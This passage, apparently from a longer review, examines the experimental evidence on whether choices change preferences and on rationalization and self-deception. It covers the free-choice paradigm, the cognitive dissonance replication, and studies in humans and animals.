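In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several goods, such as a toaster and a radio, let them choose between two they had rated about equally, and then asked them to rate everything again. They rated the item they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists call this widening gap the "spreading of alternatives" and have found it many times since. For fifty years, most of them took it as proof that choosing something makes people like it more.

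Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that this free-choice design would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings measure preferences imperfectly because people answer carelessly or are in a passing mood. A choice provides further information about what they already liked. When researchers use the choice to decide which item's rating they expect to rise, they tend to pick the item the person already preferred.

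For example, suppose 100 people have each just rated two art prints at 5. In fact, half of them like the first print slightly more, at 5.5 against 4.5, and the other half like the second slightly more, by the same margin. Noise in the ratings hid the difference. Their preferences never change, and when they rate the prints again, their ratings average out to what they really think. If 80 percent choose the print they really prefer, the average second rating of the chosen print will be

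0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3

and that of the rejected print will be 4.7. The chosen print seems to have gained 0.3 and the rejected one to have lost 0.3, although nobody has changed their mind.

| How the 100 people choose | Chosen print, second rating | Rejected print, second rating | Apparent spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| They see the prints and choose between the two ratings | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
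| They see the prints and choose after both ratings | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| They choose blindly between the two ratings | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Chen and Risen tested the order in the table's second line, in which participants rate the items twice and only then choose. The ratings still spread. The choice came too late to affect them, so the spreading must have come from preferences the participants already had.

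Adding a control group that rates twice without choosing does not necessarily help. On average, about a quarter of participants choose the item they had rated lower. Researchers often excluded these people but could not exclude the controls who would have done the same. The remaining choosers were therefore more likely than the controls to have a firm preference for the higher-rated item, and so to show spreading.

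Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that spreading follows whenever ratings are noisy and preferences guide both ratings and choices. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that spreading does not always follow under these conditions, though the theorem holds in a particular case. But the example of the prints shows that spreading can occur without any change in preference, so the traditional design can't establish that choosing changes preferences, though Chen and Risen do not deny that it might.

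### Choosing blind

One way around the problem is to prevent existing preferences from influencing choices. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, did this with young children and capuchin monkeys, and Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, did it with adults.

Sharot and colleagues asked people to imagine spending next year's holiday at each of 80 destinations and to rate how happy they would be there, from 1 (unhappy) to 6 (extremely happy). They then told participants that the study was about subliminal decisions, and showed them a published article on the subject to make this convincing. They said that on each trial the names of two destinations would flash up for two thousandths of a second, too briefly to see, and that participants should press a button for the one they preferred. In reality, only strings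 of symbols appeared. After the button press, the computer displayed two destinations, such as Greece and Thailand, with a star above the one on the side the participant had picked. The analysis used the pairs in which the participant had given both destinations the same rating, which were about three quarters of the total.

When the 21 participants rated the destinations again, their ratings rose for the ones they had "chosen" and did not change for the ones they had "rejected". In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the choice and participants only pressed a button to report it, and no ratings changed. The second of these included the strings of symbols to rule out any emotional effect, because people often use such strings in place of swear words. People therefore seem to revise their preferences only when they believe they made the decision themselves.

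The increase was small. Commentators on Cushman's article have quoted it as both 0.06 and 0.08 points on the six-point scale. The text of the original paper gives only the results of statistical tests, and its chart shows the averages as bars without numbers, so readers have to estimate them by eye. The discrepancy matters little. The average would rise by 0.08 if one chosen destination in every twelve or thirteen moved up by a point and the rest stayed the same, and by 0.06 if one in seventeen did.

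The statistical uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two readings. With 21 people, the average increase was 2.4 times its standard error (t = 2.4). If the increase was 0.08, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.15. The difference between chosen and rejected destinations, which is closer to what Brehm measured, was not significant at the usual threshold.

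The same result looks more impressive as a standardized effect. Dividing 2.4 by the square root of 21 gives about 0.5, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized. This compares the average shift with how much the shift varied between participants. But each participant's shift was itself an average over about thirty chosen destinations, which cancels out much of the noise. An effect of 0.5 therefore means that people shifted fairly consistently, and the size of the shift is still 0.06 or 0.08.

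In Medical Xpress' *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010), Sharot says the effect is "much smaller than what we usually see" in studies where people know what they are choosing between. Much of the spreading in older studies therefore probably reflected preferences people already had, as Chen and Risen suspected.

Other studies suggest that a real effect remains. MindBlog (2011) reproduces the abstract of a brain-imaging study that responded to Chen and Risen by adding a suitable control condition. People's ratings changed after they made a choice, as did activity in the striatum, a brain region that responds to expected reward. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined studies using corrected versions of the free-choice design and concluded that choosing does change preferences. Simulations indicate that some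 corrections work better than others, so a combined estimate depends partly on which corrections the researchers accept.

These studies leave the explanation open. Sharot and colleagues point out that their result fits both dissonance theory and self-perception theory. Like the Harmon-Joneses, they suggest that the change in preference may help people stick to a decision. When two options are equally attractive, a very small change would be enough for that, so the effect fits this explanation better than one in which people learn something important.

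### Defending a choice one did not make

People will also explain choices that they never made. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected instead. Participants usually failed to notice and explained why they had preferred it. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen lacked. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

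The earrings could not have been the reason for the original choice, so this is unusually clear evidence that people can invent reasons sincerely and without effort. But it doesn't show that they form a lasting belief in those reasons. Someone handed a photograph and asked to explain her choice may simply describe what is attractive about the face in front of her.

A later experiment addressed this by having participants choose between the same pairs again and rate the faces. They became more likely to choose the faces they had originally rejected but believed they had chosen. They also rated these faces as more attractive, even at the end of the experiment, when they saw each face on its own. Chen and Risen's objection does not explain this result, because if a choice reveals what someone liked all along, participants should have kept preferring the face they originally picked.

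The choice blindness experiment is also limited as evidence for an adaptive account. Participants compared strangers' faces with nothing at stake, and the trick was bound to mislead them about their tastes. The experiment shows that people can treat an apparent choice as a reason to change their preferences, but it doesn't show whether doing so normally helps them.

### Arguing against one's own opinion

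In the free-choice design, people pick something they already like, but dissonance theory makes a more surprising prediction about people who act against their opinions. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the classic test, which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants performed a boring task, and the experimenters then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was interesting. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who received $20 did.

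If rewards simply strengthened whatever people said, the larger payment should have had the larger effect. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 could only make sense of it by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad. Self-perception theory also explains the result. Anyone who hears a man praise a task for $20 will suspect that he did it for the money, and the man may draw the same conclusion about himself. The experiment therefore counts against a simple theory of reward, but it doesn't show that discomfort caused the change.

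Later researchers mostly asked students to write an essay instead of telling a lie. The essay had to support an unpopular policy, such as higher tuition fees, and the researchers either reminded students that they were free to refuse or just told them to begin. Dissonance theory predicts that students who feel free will change their opinion more, since they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote. In a typical experiment from 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students who opposed a campus alcohol ban to write an essay. Those who wrote in favour of the ban under free choice changed their opinions far more than the rest, with a standardized effect of 2.4. But each condition had only ten people, and effects that large are very rare in social psychology.

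Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Laboratories at 39 universities in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. The researchers fixed their methods and analyses in advance and had other experts approve them. In nearly all the laboratories, the topic was a proposed increase in tuition fees. Some students were reminded that they could refuse before they wrote arguments for the increase, and others were simply told to write them. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

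| Average answer | For the increase, free to refuse | For the increase, told to write | Other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no effect on their opinions. The standardized difference between the first two groups was −0.03 (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so any effect of choice in this experiment was tiny at most. But writing in favour of the increase made students about half a point more favourable to it than writing about something else did, a standardized effect of 0.26.

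Their support rose by one point from the earlier survey, but support in the comparison group also rose by almost half a point, so the essay can account for only about half of the change. Perhaps some of the rest came from students whose first answers were so near the bottom of the scale that they had little room to move down. Even after the essay, the average student still strongly opposed paying more.

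Vaidis and colleagues also avoided a source of bias in the older studies by keeping everyone in their main analysis. Researchers have usually dropped participants who refused to write the essay or argued for the wrong side, sometimes about a fifth of the people asked to argue against their own view. Those with the strongest opinions are the most likely to refuse and the least likely to change their minds, so dropping them makes the remaining group look more persuadable. When Vaidis and colleagues left these students out, as the older studies had, they still found no effect of choice.

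Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science (*Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*) that the effect of writing the essay tends to support dissonance theory's core hypothesis. The evidence for this is mixed. Students who argued for higher fees did feel more uncomfortable and conflicted, which self-perception theory does not predict. But if discomfort drove the change in attitude, students who felt more of it should have changed more. Among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students were less favourable to the increase. They may have been uncomfortable because they had failed to change their minds, but the study was not designed to settle this.

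A simpler explanation is that the students persuaded themselves. They spent several minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees, some of which may have been good, while the comparison group spent much less time thinking about the subject. If so, the students changed their minds because of the arguments, not because they needed to justify having written the essay. Researchers could test this by asking people with no opinion about a policy to argue for it. These people would have nothing to justify, so any change in their views would have to come from the arguments or from watching themselves make them.

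### How dissonance theorists responded

*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) is the replication team's reply to three commentaries, none of them by Croyle or Cooper. The Harmon-Joneses offered the main defence of the theory. They point out that the students who were simply told to write still rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case both of the groups being compared had something to justify.

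Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, raised a similar possibility and reanalysed the data by how free the students said they felt instead of by the instructions they received. Among those who wrote in favour of the policy, only those who reported a lot of freedom changed their opinions. Dissonance theory predicts this, but the result is a correlation. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong opinions may have felt less free to write the essay and also been less willing to change their minds. They add that the relationship ran the other way among students who wrote about other topics, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

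Sleegers and colleagues also checked how free participants had felt in 61 earlier studies. The Harmon-Joneses were right that the low-choice group in the replication reported feeling freer than usual. But in nine of the earlier studies the low-choice group reported feeling even freer, and the researchers still interpreted their results as supporting the theory. Today's consent forms emphasize that taking part is voluntary, which may make it difficult to create a real feeling of compulsion. That would help explain the failure to replicate, but it would also mean that this kind of experiment is no longer a good test of the theory.

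The Harmon-Joneses also objected that students might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, that the essays might have been too long, and that a short unrelated task at the start might have made the subject seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that discomfort about the pandemic should then also have eliminated the effect of writing the essay, which it did not. They also argue that if a brief unrelated task could prevent dissonance, people would hardly ever experience it in everyday life, since they have almost always just been doing something else.

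This last point also matters for adaptive accounts, because natural selection could favour a tendency only if it made a difference outside the laboratory. If many things prevent the effect, as its defenders argue, it is less plausible that the effect evolved for a purpose.

The older evidence can't make up for the failed replication. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 earlier essay experiments, with a median of 13.5 people per condition. A study comparing two groups needs about 86 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. None of the 104 experiments had groups that large, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. With samples this small, many true effects would go undetected, and those that reached significance would tend to look much larger than they are. If journals mainly published the successes, the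 literature could look strong even if the effect of choice were close to zero.

The replication by Sleegers and colleagues undermines the claim that people change their opinions to fit what they have done only if they felt free to choose. The researchers do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one of the methods for studying it.

### Whether the effect is too small or too rare to matter

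Several of Cushman's commentators questioned the evidence in 2020, before the replication. Cushman had written that it is hard to see people's readiness to believe their own rationalizations as anything but "gross errors". The psychologist Tom Stafford answers that the effects in experiments are small and reveal little about how widespread rationalization is. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argue that rationalization is rare and mostly confined to choices between similar options, whereas people reason about what to do all the time. Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann want researchers to measure how common rationalizations are and how often they help before building a theory that assumes they are common and useful.

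Dahl and Waltzer's point fits the design of the experiments. Brehm and Sharot both offered people pairs of options that those people had rated about equally, so the results do not show that people talk themselves into options they clearly dislike. The students who wrote in favor of higher fees, against their own interests, come closer to testing this, and they still disliked higher fees afterward.

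The averages in these studies do not distinguish a weak effect from a rare one. If ratings rise by 0.08 on average, everyone may have shifted slightly, or a few people may have shifted a lot while the rest stayed put. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people many times and compare how much each person's ratings move after a choice with how much they move without one. This matters for an adaptive account because a large change in the few cases where someone has something to learn might be valuable, but a tiny change in every preference would probably make little difference to anyone's life.

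Cushman replies that the experiments are poorly suited to measuring the effect because the choices in them are arbitrary. Pressing a button to choose between two strings of symbols has nothing to do with the merits of Greece, so a sensible learner should infer little from the choice. He would therefore expect small effects in the laboratory and larger ones where people's actions reflect real information.

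This is a reasonable reply to Stafford, but it fits some of the experiments better than others. When the computer openly chose the destination, participants knew that the choice was not evidence of their own tastes, and they did not change their ratings. In the blind-choice experiment, however, Sharot and colleagues worked to persuade participants that their choices expressed a real, if unconscious, preference. Participants who believed this had a reason to learn from their button presses. The small effect may mean that participants doubted the story, or that they thought a choice based on a two-millisecond glimpse was weak evidence of what they preferred. It may also mean that people learn little from their own choices even when they think those choices are informative.

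The replication is harder for Cushman to explain. A student should learn slightly more about herself from an essay she agrees to write than from one she is told to write, so if people learn from their own behaviour, she should change her opinion more when she feels free. The students who got the reminder did feel freer, but their opinions changed no more than the others' did. Cushman could answer that agreeing to help an experimenter is also uninformative, since most people would do it whatever they thought about fees. That may be right, but if every small effect can be explained this way, the explanation needs to be tested separately.

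A suitable experiment would vary how much people can learn from their own actions. Participants would play a game in which they win money by picking abstract symbols, too quickly to keep track of what each one pays. In one group, each symbol would have a fixed value, so players would gradually form habits that reflect it. In the other group, the values would change at random each round, so any habits would be useless. Participants would then rate the symbols, choose quickly between pairs they had rated equally, and rate them again.

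Chen and Risen's objection would apply if the researchers only compared chosen and rejected symbols, because players in the first group would have real preferences that their ratings missed. The researchers could avoid this problem by using the method from the choice-blindness studies. After each choice, the computer would show the player the symbol she had supposedly picked, but on a random half of the trials it would show the one she had rejected. Chance would then determine which symbol she believed she had chosen, so her existing preferences could not explain why she came to like it more.

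If Cushman is right, players' ratings of a symbol should rise more in the first group than in the second when they believe they chose it. If people just want to be consistent, the increase should be about the same in both groups. Equal increases would count against his account only if players had some sense of whether their habits were reliable, which the researchers could check by asking them to bet on their choices before they rate the symbols again.

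A larger increase in the first group would show that people learn more from informative actions, but not that they benefit from it. To test for a benefit, some players would need to see their true choices and then use the symbols in a new game, where they would have time to think and could win more by knowing the values. If the learning helps, they should do better than players from the same group who rated the symbols twice without choosing between them.

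## Experiments that separate the proposed functions

People seem to adjust their preferences slightly to fit their choices, but all three proposals predict this. To tell the proposals apart, researchers have to vary something that should matter under one proposal but not another. If people rationalize to protect their reputations, they should do it more in front of an audience. If rationalizing helps them stick to their plans, they should do it most when they are ready to act. If it exists only to help people argue, other animals should not do it.

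### Acting in front of other people

In 1992, the psychologist Dianne Tice published three experiments in which people presented themselves as having a particular trait, some publicly and some in private. Those who did so publicly changed their view of themselves more, although both groups had behaved in the same way. In the second experiment, Tice also recorded how close participants later sat to a stranger, who was secretly working for her, and whether they spoke. Presenting the trait publicly changed this behaviour too, even though participants did not know anyone was watching.

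In the third experiment, people changed more after a public performance if they had a choice about giving it, if they drew on episodes from their own past instead of following a script, and if they expected to meet the audience again. Altay and Mercier's idea that stated reasons work as promises predicts the effect of a future meeting, since people have more reason to keep up an image with someone they will see again. But self-perception theory could explain some of the results. A person who calls herself outgoing in front of others who might contradict her may take this as better evidence that she is outgoing than if she had said it alone.

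Later experiments suggest that people can change before they perform. In one with 422 participants, researchers asked people to write a self-introduction that would make them seem extraverted or introverted, and measured their personality again just before they wrote it. People moved towards the trait they were about to present in both cases, but more so for extraversion, the only one they considered desirable. They had not yet written anything, so they could not have been learning from their own performance. They might have been thinking of times when they had behaved that way, much as Kunda's participants searched their memories for evidence that they were extraverted.

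Ueda and Yamagata (2026), in *Internalization of self-presentation may not generalize to socially undesirable traits*, tested this explanation with 227 Japanese students. They described introversion in words that the students rated as undesirable, at an average of 2.78 on a seven-point scale. At least a week after taking a personality test, the students prepared to present themselves as introverted by recalling times when they had been introverted, then retook the test. Their scores hardly changed, with an average shift of one hundredth of the standard deviation of the shifts. The researchers had decided in advance on the smallest average shift they would count as meaningful, and they could rule out a shift that large.

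Recalling relevant episodes is therefore not always enough to change how people see themselves. Ueda and Yamagata conclude that people may deceive themselves only when the trait is attractive. Their conclusion fits von Hippel and Trivers's theory, because people gain little by convincing others that they have an unattractive trait. It fits Quilty-Dunn's account equally well, because people who want to think well of themselves should resist an unflattering description even in private. All the students in this experiment prepared to present an undesirable trait, so the contrast with desirable traits depends on earlier studies. A better test would hold the trait constant and vary what the audience wants, for example by telling some students they were applying for a job that suits quiet people.

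### Choosing what one can justify

An audience can also affect people's reasons before they act. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked 372 marketing students to choose among products. He told some that their choices would remain confidential. He told the others that a booklet would list their choices by name, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify them.

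Some of the choices tested the attraction effect. In one, students chose between a six-pack of beer for $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and one for $2.80 with a rating of 75. For some students, Simonson added a third beer, also rated 75, for $3.10. This beer gives no reason to change one's preference between the other two, because the $2.80 beer is just as good and cheaper. But it gives students an argument for choosing the $2.80 beer, which is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. Other students saw a third beer that was clearly worse than the $1.90 one.

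| Option | Extra share when the added product made it look good, choices confidential | Extra share, students expecting to justify |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer | 16 points | 33 points |
| $2.80 beer | 10 points | 34 points |
| Car with the smoother ride | 30 points | 48 points |
| Car with the better fuel economy | 38 points | 49 points |

Each figure compares the option's share when the added product was clearly worse than that option with its share when the added product was clearly worse than the competing option. The shares moved more when students expected to justify their choices, by about 17 points on average. The added product also affected students whose choices were confidential, so the effect did not require an audience. Researchers have mostly demonstrated the attraction effect with products described by a few numbers, and it may be less common when shoppers can look at the products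 themselves.

Simonson also predicted that expecting to justify a choice would push students towards compromises. Products gained about 17.5 points on average when they were the middle option, but expecting to justify the choice made almost no difference, although a pilot study with 147 students had found an effect. Simonson suggests that his instructions were less convincing at two of the three universities in the main study, and the students at his own university did show the effect. The students who were supposed to expect questions rated their chance of having to justify their choices at only 4.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.2 for the others.

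Having to justify a choice can affect people from different cultures differently. In *Reasons as Carriers of Culture*, Briley, Morris and Simonson (2000) compared Chinese participants in Hong Kong with North Americans. The two groups were about equally likely to choose compromise products when they did not have to explain their decisions. Being asked for reasons made the Hong Kong participants more likely to compromise and the North Americans less likely to. The kinds of reasons participants gave statistically accounted for the difference in their choices. The researchers found similar patterns when they compared Japanese with North American participants, and Asian-Americans with European-Americans. In two further studies, Hong Kong participants rated proverbs and reasons that favour compromise more highly than Americans did.

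This seems to conflict with Simonson's pilot study, in which American students who expected an audience compromised more. Mercier (2009), in *The compromise effect or, cross-cultural psychology is messy*, suggests two different processes are involved. Someone writing down a reason looks for the option that is easiest to justify, which depends on her culture. Someone who expects to face a classroom looks for the option people are least likely to criticize, usually the middle one. In a further study by Simonson that supports this distinction, 100 other students predicted how a class would react, and they thought a middle option would attract less criticism but be no easier to justify. Mercier's explanation is plausible, but the evidence that an audience pushes Americans towards compromise is weaker than he implies, because the larger study did not confirm the effect overall.

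Mercier adds two complications. Among Americans, only people who particularly want to feel unique seem to move towards extreme options when they have to give reasons. People in Hong Kong who were partly immersed in Western culture compromised more when researchers tested them in Chinese than in English, but this difference disappeared when they had to do something else at the same time. So culture seemed to affect their choices through some more effortful process, rather than by changing their immediate preferences.

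As Altay and Mercier argue, these results are better evidence for the social accounts than for Cushman's. But asking for a reason may just remind people of rules they learned growing up, such as proverbs about moderation, even if they do not care what the experimenter thinks. The experiments also test how reasons influence a choice, not whether people come to believe a justification for something they have already done, so they are more relevant to advance rationalization than to the gambler and her horse.

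### Expecting to persuade someone

Von Hippel and Trivers predict more specifically that people will inflate their private beliefs when they stand to gain by convincing others. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this with 288 participants at a laboratory in Munich. Everyone took an intelligence test in an anonymous group of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn €15 if, in short face-to-face interviews, they persuaded "employers" that they had done well. The other half did not yet know about the interviews.

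Next, all participants privately estimated the probability that they had scored in the top two of their group. The payment rule gave them the best chance of winning a €3 prize if they reported their true beliefs. Half of each group scores in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50 percent. Estimates averaged 57.8 percent among participants who did not know about the interviews and 62.0 percent among those who expected to persuade someone.

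The 4.2-point difference was barely statistically significant, and would not have been without one participant in the comparison group who had put the probability at 5 percent. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore repeated the experiment with 400 new participants. This time, the averages were 54.4 and 60.8 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was about 2 to 11 points. With the two samples combined, the interval was about 3 to 9 points.

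They then tested whether confidence helps people persuade. Before the interviews, a computer gave each contestant a coloured ball as a hint. People in the top two had a 75 percent chance of getting a black ball and a 25 percent chance of getting a red one, and the chances were reversed for everyone else. Someone who had put her chances of being in the top two at 60 percent should raise them to about 82 percent after a black ball and lower them to about 33 percent after a red one. Since one contestant in four received a misleading ball by chance, the researchers could compare people who had performed equally well but now differed in confidence.

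In the interviews, contestants said in one sentence how likely they were to be in the top two. The employers then estimated the same probability and could earn money for accuracy. For each extra point of confidence that a contestant gained from the feedback, the employers' estimates rose by about a third of a point. Most of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for the number the contestant had stated, so confidence also seemed to show in her manner. A contestant who lied deliberately could have stated a higher number but might have found the manner harder to imitate.

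However, self-deception probably brought little benefit. If expecting an interview raises confidence by 4.2 points, and each point of confidence raises the employer's estimate by 0.32 points, the total gain is only about 1.3 points. Self-deception also cost very little. A contestant with a true chance of 50 percent would have lost about one cent on average under the payment rule by raising her estimate from 57.8 to 62.0 percent. The payments therefore gave participants little reason to be honest if they had another reason to exaggerate. At the end of the second experiment, the researchers looked for several such reasons, including a wish to appear consistent to the experimenter or to feel less guilty about lying, and found no evidence for them.

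If self-deception evolved to get past listeners who can detect lies, confidence should matter more when listeners are better at detecting them. Schwardmann and van der Weele gave employers in a third of the sessions a three-minute lesson in spotting liars. By accident, very few contestants in those sessions received misleading feedback, which made it hard to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of having done well. The results are therefore weak evidence either way, though they suggest that the trained employers ignored confidence and still recognized good performers, which would count against the theory.

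*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) tested whether wanting to persuade others makes people overconfident and whether that overconfidence makes them more persuasive. The experiment paid some participants for forming accurate beliefs about their score on a test and others for convincing a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more, and when they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that was more likely to bring good news. The confidence they gained also made them more persuasive, whereas in the Munich experiment the confidence that made people more persuasive came from random feedback. But because Soldà and colleagues paid the two groups for different things, some people who expected to persuade others may just have cared less about accuracy.

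Together, these experiments give von Hippel and Trivers's theory its best support. The participants had finished the test, so extra confidence could not have improved their performance, and they had done nothing new that could teach them about their ability. The Harmon-Joneses and Cushman would therefore have had little reason to predict the result. But the participants were estimating their own scores, and nobody asked them to justify anything. The process that adjusts people's self-confidence before an interview might not be the one they use to explain why they kept a stranger's money.

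### Reasoning alone and reasoning together

Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory predicts that people will catch mistakes in other people's arguments that they would miss in their own. Psychologists have often tested this with a puzzle that Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break it.

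People rarely correct such mistakes by thinking further. Mercier and Sperber cite a 1976 study by Jonathan Evans and Wason as evidence that people who reason about an intuitive conclusion tend to rationalize it. Evans and Wason gave participants supposed solutions to the card puzzle, several of them wrong, and asked them to explain why the solutions were right. Participants confidently justified whichever solution they received.

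Groups do much better. In 1998, the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9 percent of the individual students solved it, compared with 75 percent of the groups. If a group succeeded exactly when at least one member could have solved the puzzle alone, we would expect about 38 percent of groups of five (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43 percent of groups of six to solve it. Some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have reached alone.

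In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested whether group members follow whoever sounds most certain. They gave people arguments against their answers to reasoning problems, without any sign of how confident whoever made the argument was. Many people gave up wrong answers when they read a good argument, but hardly anyone gave up a right one. Confident people were as likely to change their minds as hesitant ones.

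A stricter test is to have people judge their own arguments while thinking that they belong to someone else. Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier did this in 2016 by adapting the choice-blindness method. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers, then evaluated answers and explanations presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56 percent rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58 percent in the second. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so their criticism was partly accurate.

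The trick also required telling participants that they had given a different answer from the one they actually gave. Some may have rejected the argument to defend the answer they thought was theirs, which would be myside bias rather than better judgment. This could explain why they rejected some good arguments, but not why they rejected bad ones more often. The figures also leave out everyone who recognized their own argument. These people may have thought harder about it in the first place and been more inclined to accept it.

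Discussion does not help if the right answer never comes up. In a well-known kind of experiment, each member of a group knows some facts that the others don't, and the group must combine these facts to find the best option. But members spend most of the discussion on what they all know. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 65 studies and found that such groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Members' first opinions come largely from the shared facts, so they often agree from the beginning and have nothing to argue about. Even if people evolved to gain from arguing, then, they may not mention the facts that only they know, which are the ones most likely to change other people's minds.

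The argumentative theory was designed to explain why people are careless about their own arguments and fairly good judges of other people's, and the experiments favour it on that point. They do not show that reasoning evolved for arguing, since a group could also do better than its members if reasoning had evolved to help people solve problems alone. The card puzzle also has an answer that anyone can check once somebody explains it, whereas Dana's friends could not prove to her in the same way that she should have returned the $19.

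### Readiness to act

The Harmon-Joneses' account predicts that people will change their attitudes more when they are ready to carry out a decision. In experiments they published in 2002, people made an easy or a difficult choice, and some then thought about how to carry something out, which put them in an "action-oriented" frame of mind. Ratings of the chosen and rejected options moved furthest apart among people who had made a difficult choice and were thinking about action.

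Chen and Risen's objection applies less strongly here than to Brehm's original study. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random after the choice, any existing preference that the choice revealed should widen the gap between ratings of the chosen and rejected options equally in both groups. But the action-oriented frame of mind might make people more decisive about everything. They would then rate the option they had always preferred more clearly above the other, even though their preferences hadn't changed. Combining the manipulation with the blind choice that Sharot and colleagues used would rule this out.

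In 2008, the Harmon-Joneses and three colleagues looked for the same effect in the brain. When people are motivated to pursue something, activity at the front of the brain tends to increase on the left relative to the right. In one experiment, the researchers gave participants feedback on their brain activity so that they could learn to change it. Those who learned to reduce activity on the left relative to the right showed less spreading after a difficult choice. In a second experiment, an action-oriented frame of mind increased both relative left-side activity and spreading.

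Changing the brain activity directly is more informative than observing it, because it suggests that the motivation to act helps cause the change in attitude. But the same pattern of activity occurs when people are angry, so it reflects a general readiness to approach something rather than commitment to a particular decision. The large replication that Sleegers and colleagues defended against its critics doesn't settle whether the action-based account is correct, because the students had no further action to carry out after writing their essays. The account needs a test on a similar scale, with methods fixed in advance.

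These results favour the Harmon-Joneses over the other accounts, since the groups did not differ in whether they had an audience or anything new to learn. However, the experiments measured attitudes, and the Harmon-Joneses claim that changes in attitude help people act. To test that claim, researchers could let people choose between two exercise programmes, put half of them in an action-oriented frame of mind, and record who is still exercising a month later. If people with inflated opinions of their programme were no more likely to continue, the change in attitude would not have strengthened their commitment. Researchers would also have to check that the frame of mind did not help people continue in some other way, such as by improving their plans.

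### Other animals

Mercier and Sperber write that there is no evidence that other animals reason, if reasoning means having reasons in mind for a conclusion. An animal that changes its preferences to fit its choices is therefore not preparing to defend them. For primate evidence, Cushman cites a 2007 study by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom.

Egan and her colleagues offered six capuchin monkeys sweets in colours that each monkey seemed to like equally. If a monkey chose red over blue, the researchers then offered it blue or green, and it picked green about 60 percent of the time, as if it had come to like blue less. Monkeys that had received a sweet without choosing it did not show this tendency. Four-year-old children choosing between stickers behaved much like the monkeys.

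Chen and Risen's objection applies to this result too, because a monkey that picks red over blue may have slightly preferred red all along. Three colours can be ranked in six ways, and red is above blue in three of them: red, blue, green; red, green, blue; and green, red, blue. Green is above blue in the last two. If all rankings are equally likely, a monkey whose tastes never change will choose green over blue two thirds of the time, which is slightly more often than the monkeys did.

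In 2010, Egan and her colleagues answered this objection by hiding the options from monkeys and children while they chose, so that earlier preferences could not guide the choice. Both groups still liked the rejected option less afterward. This is better evidence that choosing can change an animal's preferences, but few monkeys have taken part in such experiments.

Pigeons have shown something like the tendency to value what one has worked for. In 2000, Tricia Clement, Thomas Zentall and colleagues trained pigeons to peck a light before they could earn food by choosing the right colour. On some trials, one peck was enough, and the right colour was, for example, red. On others, the pigeons had to peck 20 times, and the right colour was yellow. The food was the same in both cases. When the pigeons later chose between the two colours, they picked the one that had followed the harder work about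 two-thirds of the time.

Zentall prefers a simpler explanation for the pigeons' behaviour than self-justification, which might explain the same behaviour in a person. A pigeon is worse off after 20 pecks than after one, so the colour that signals food marks a greater improvement and becomes more attractive. Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in 2007, despite following the original procedure closely, so the effect may depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

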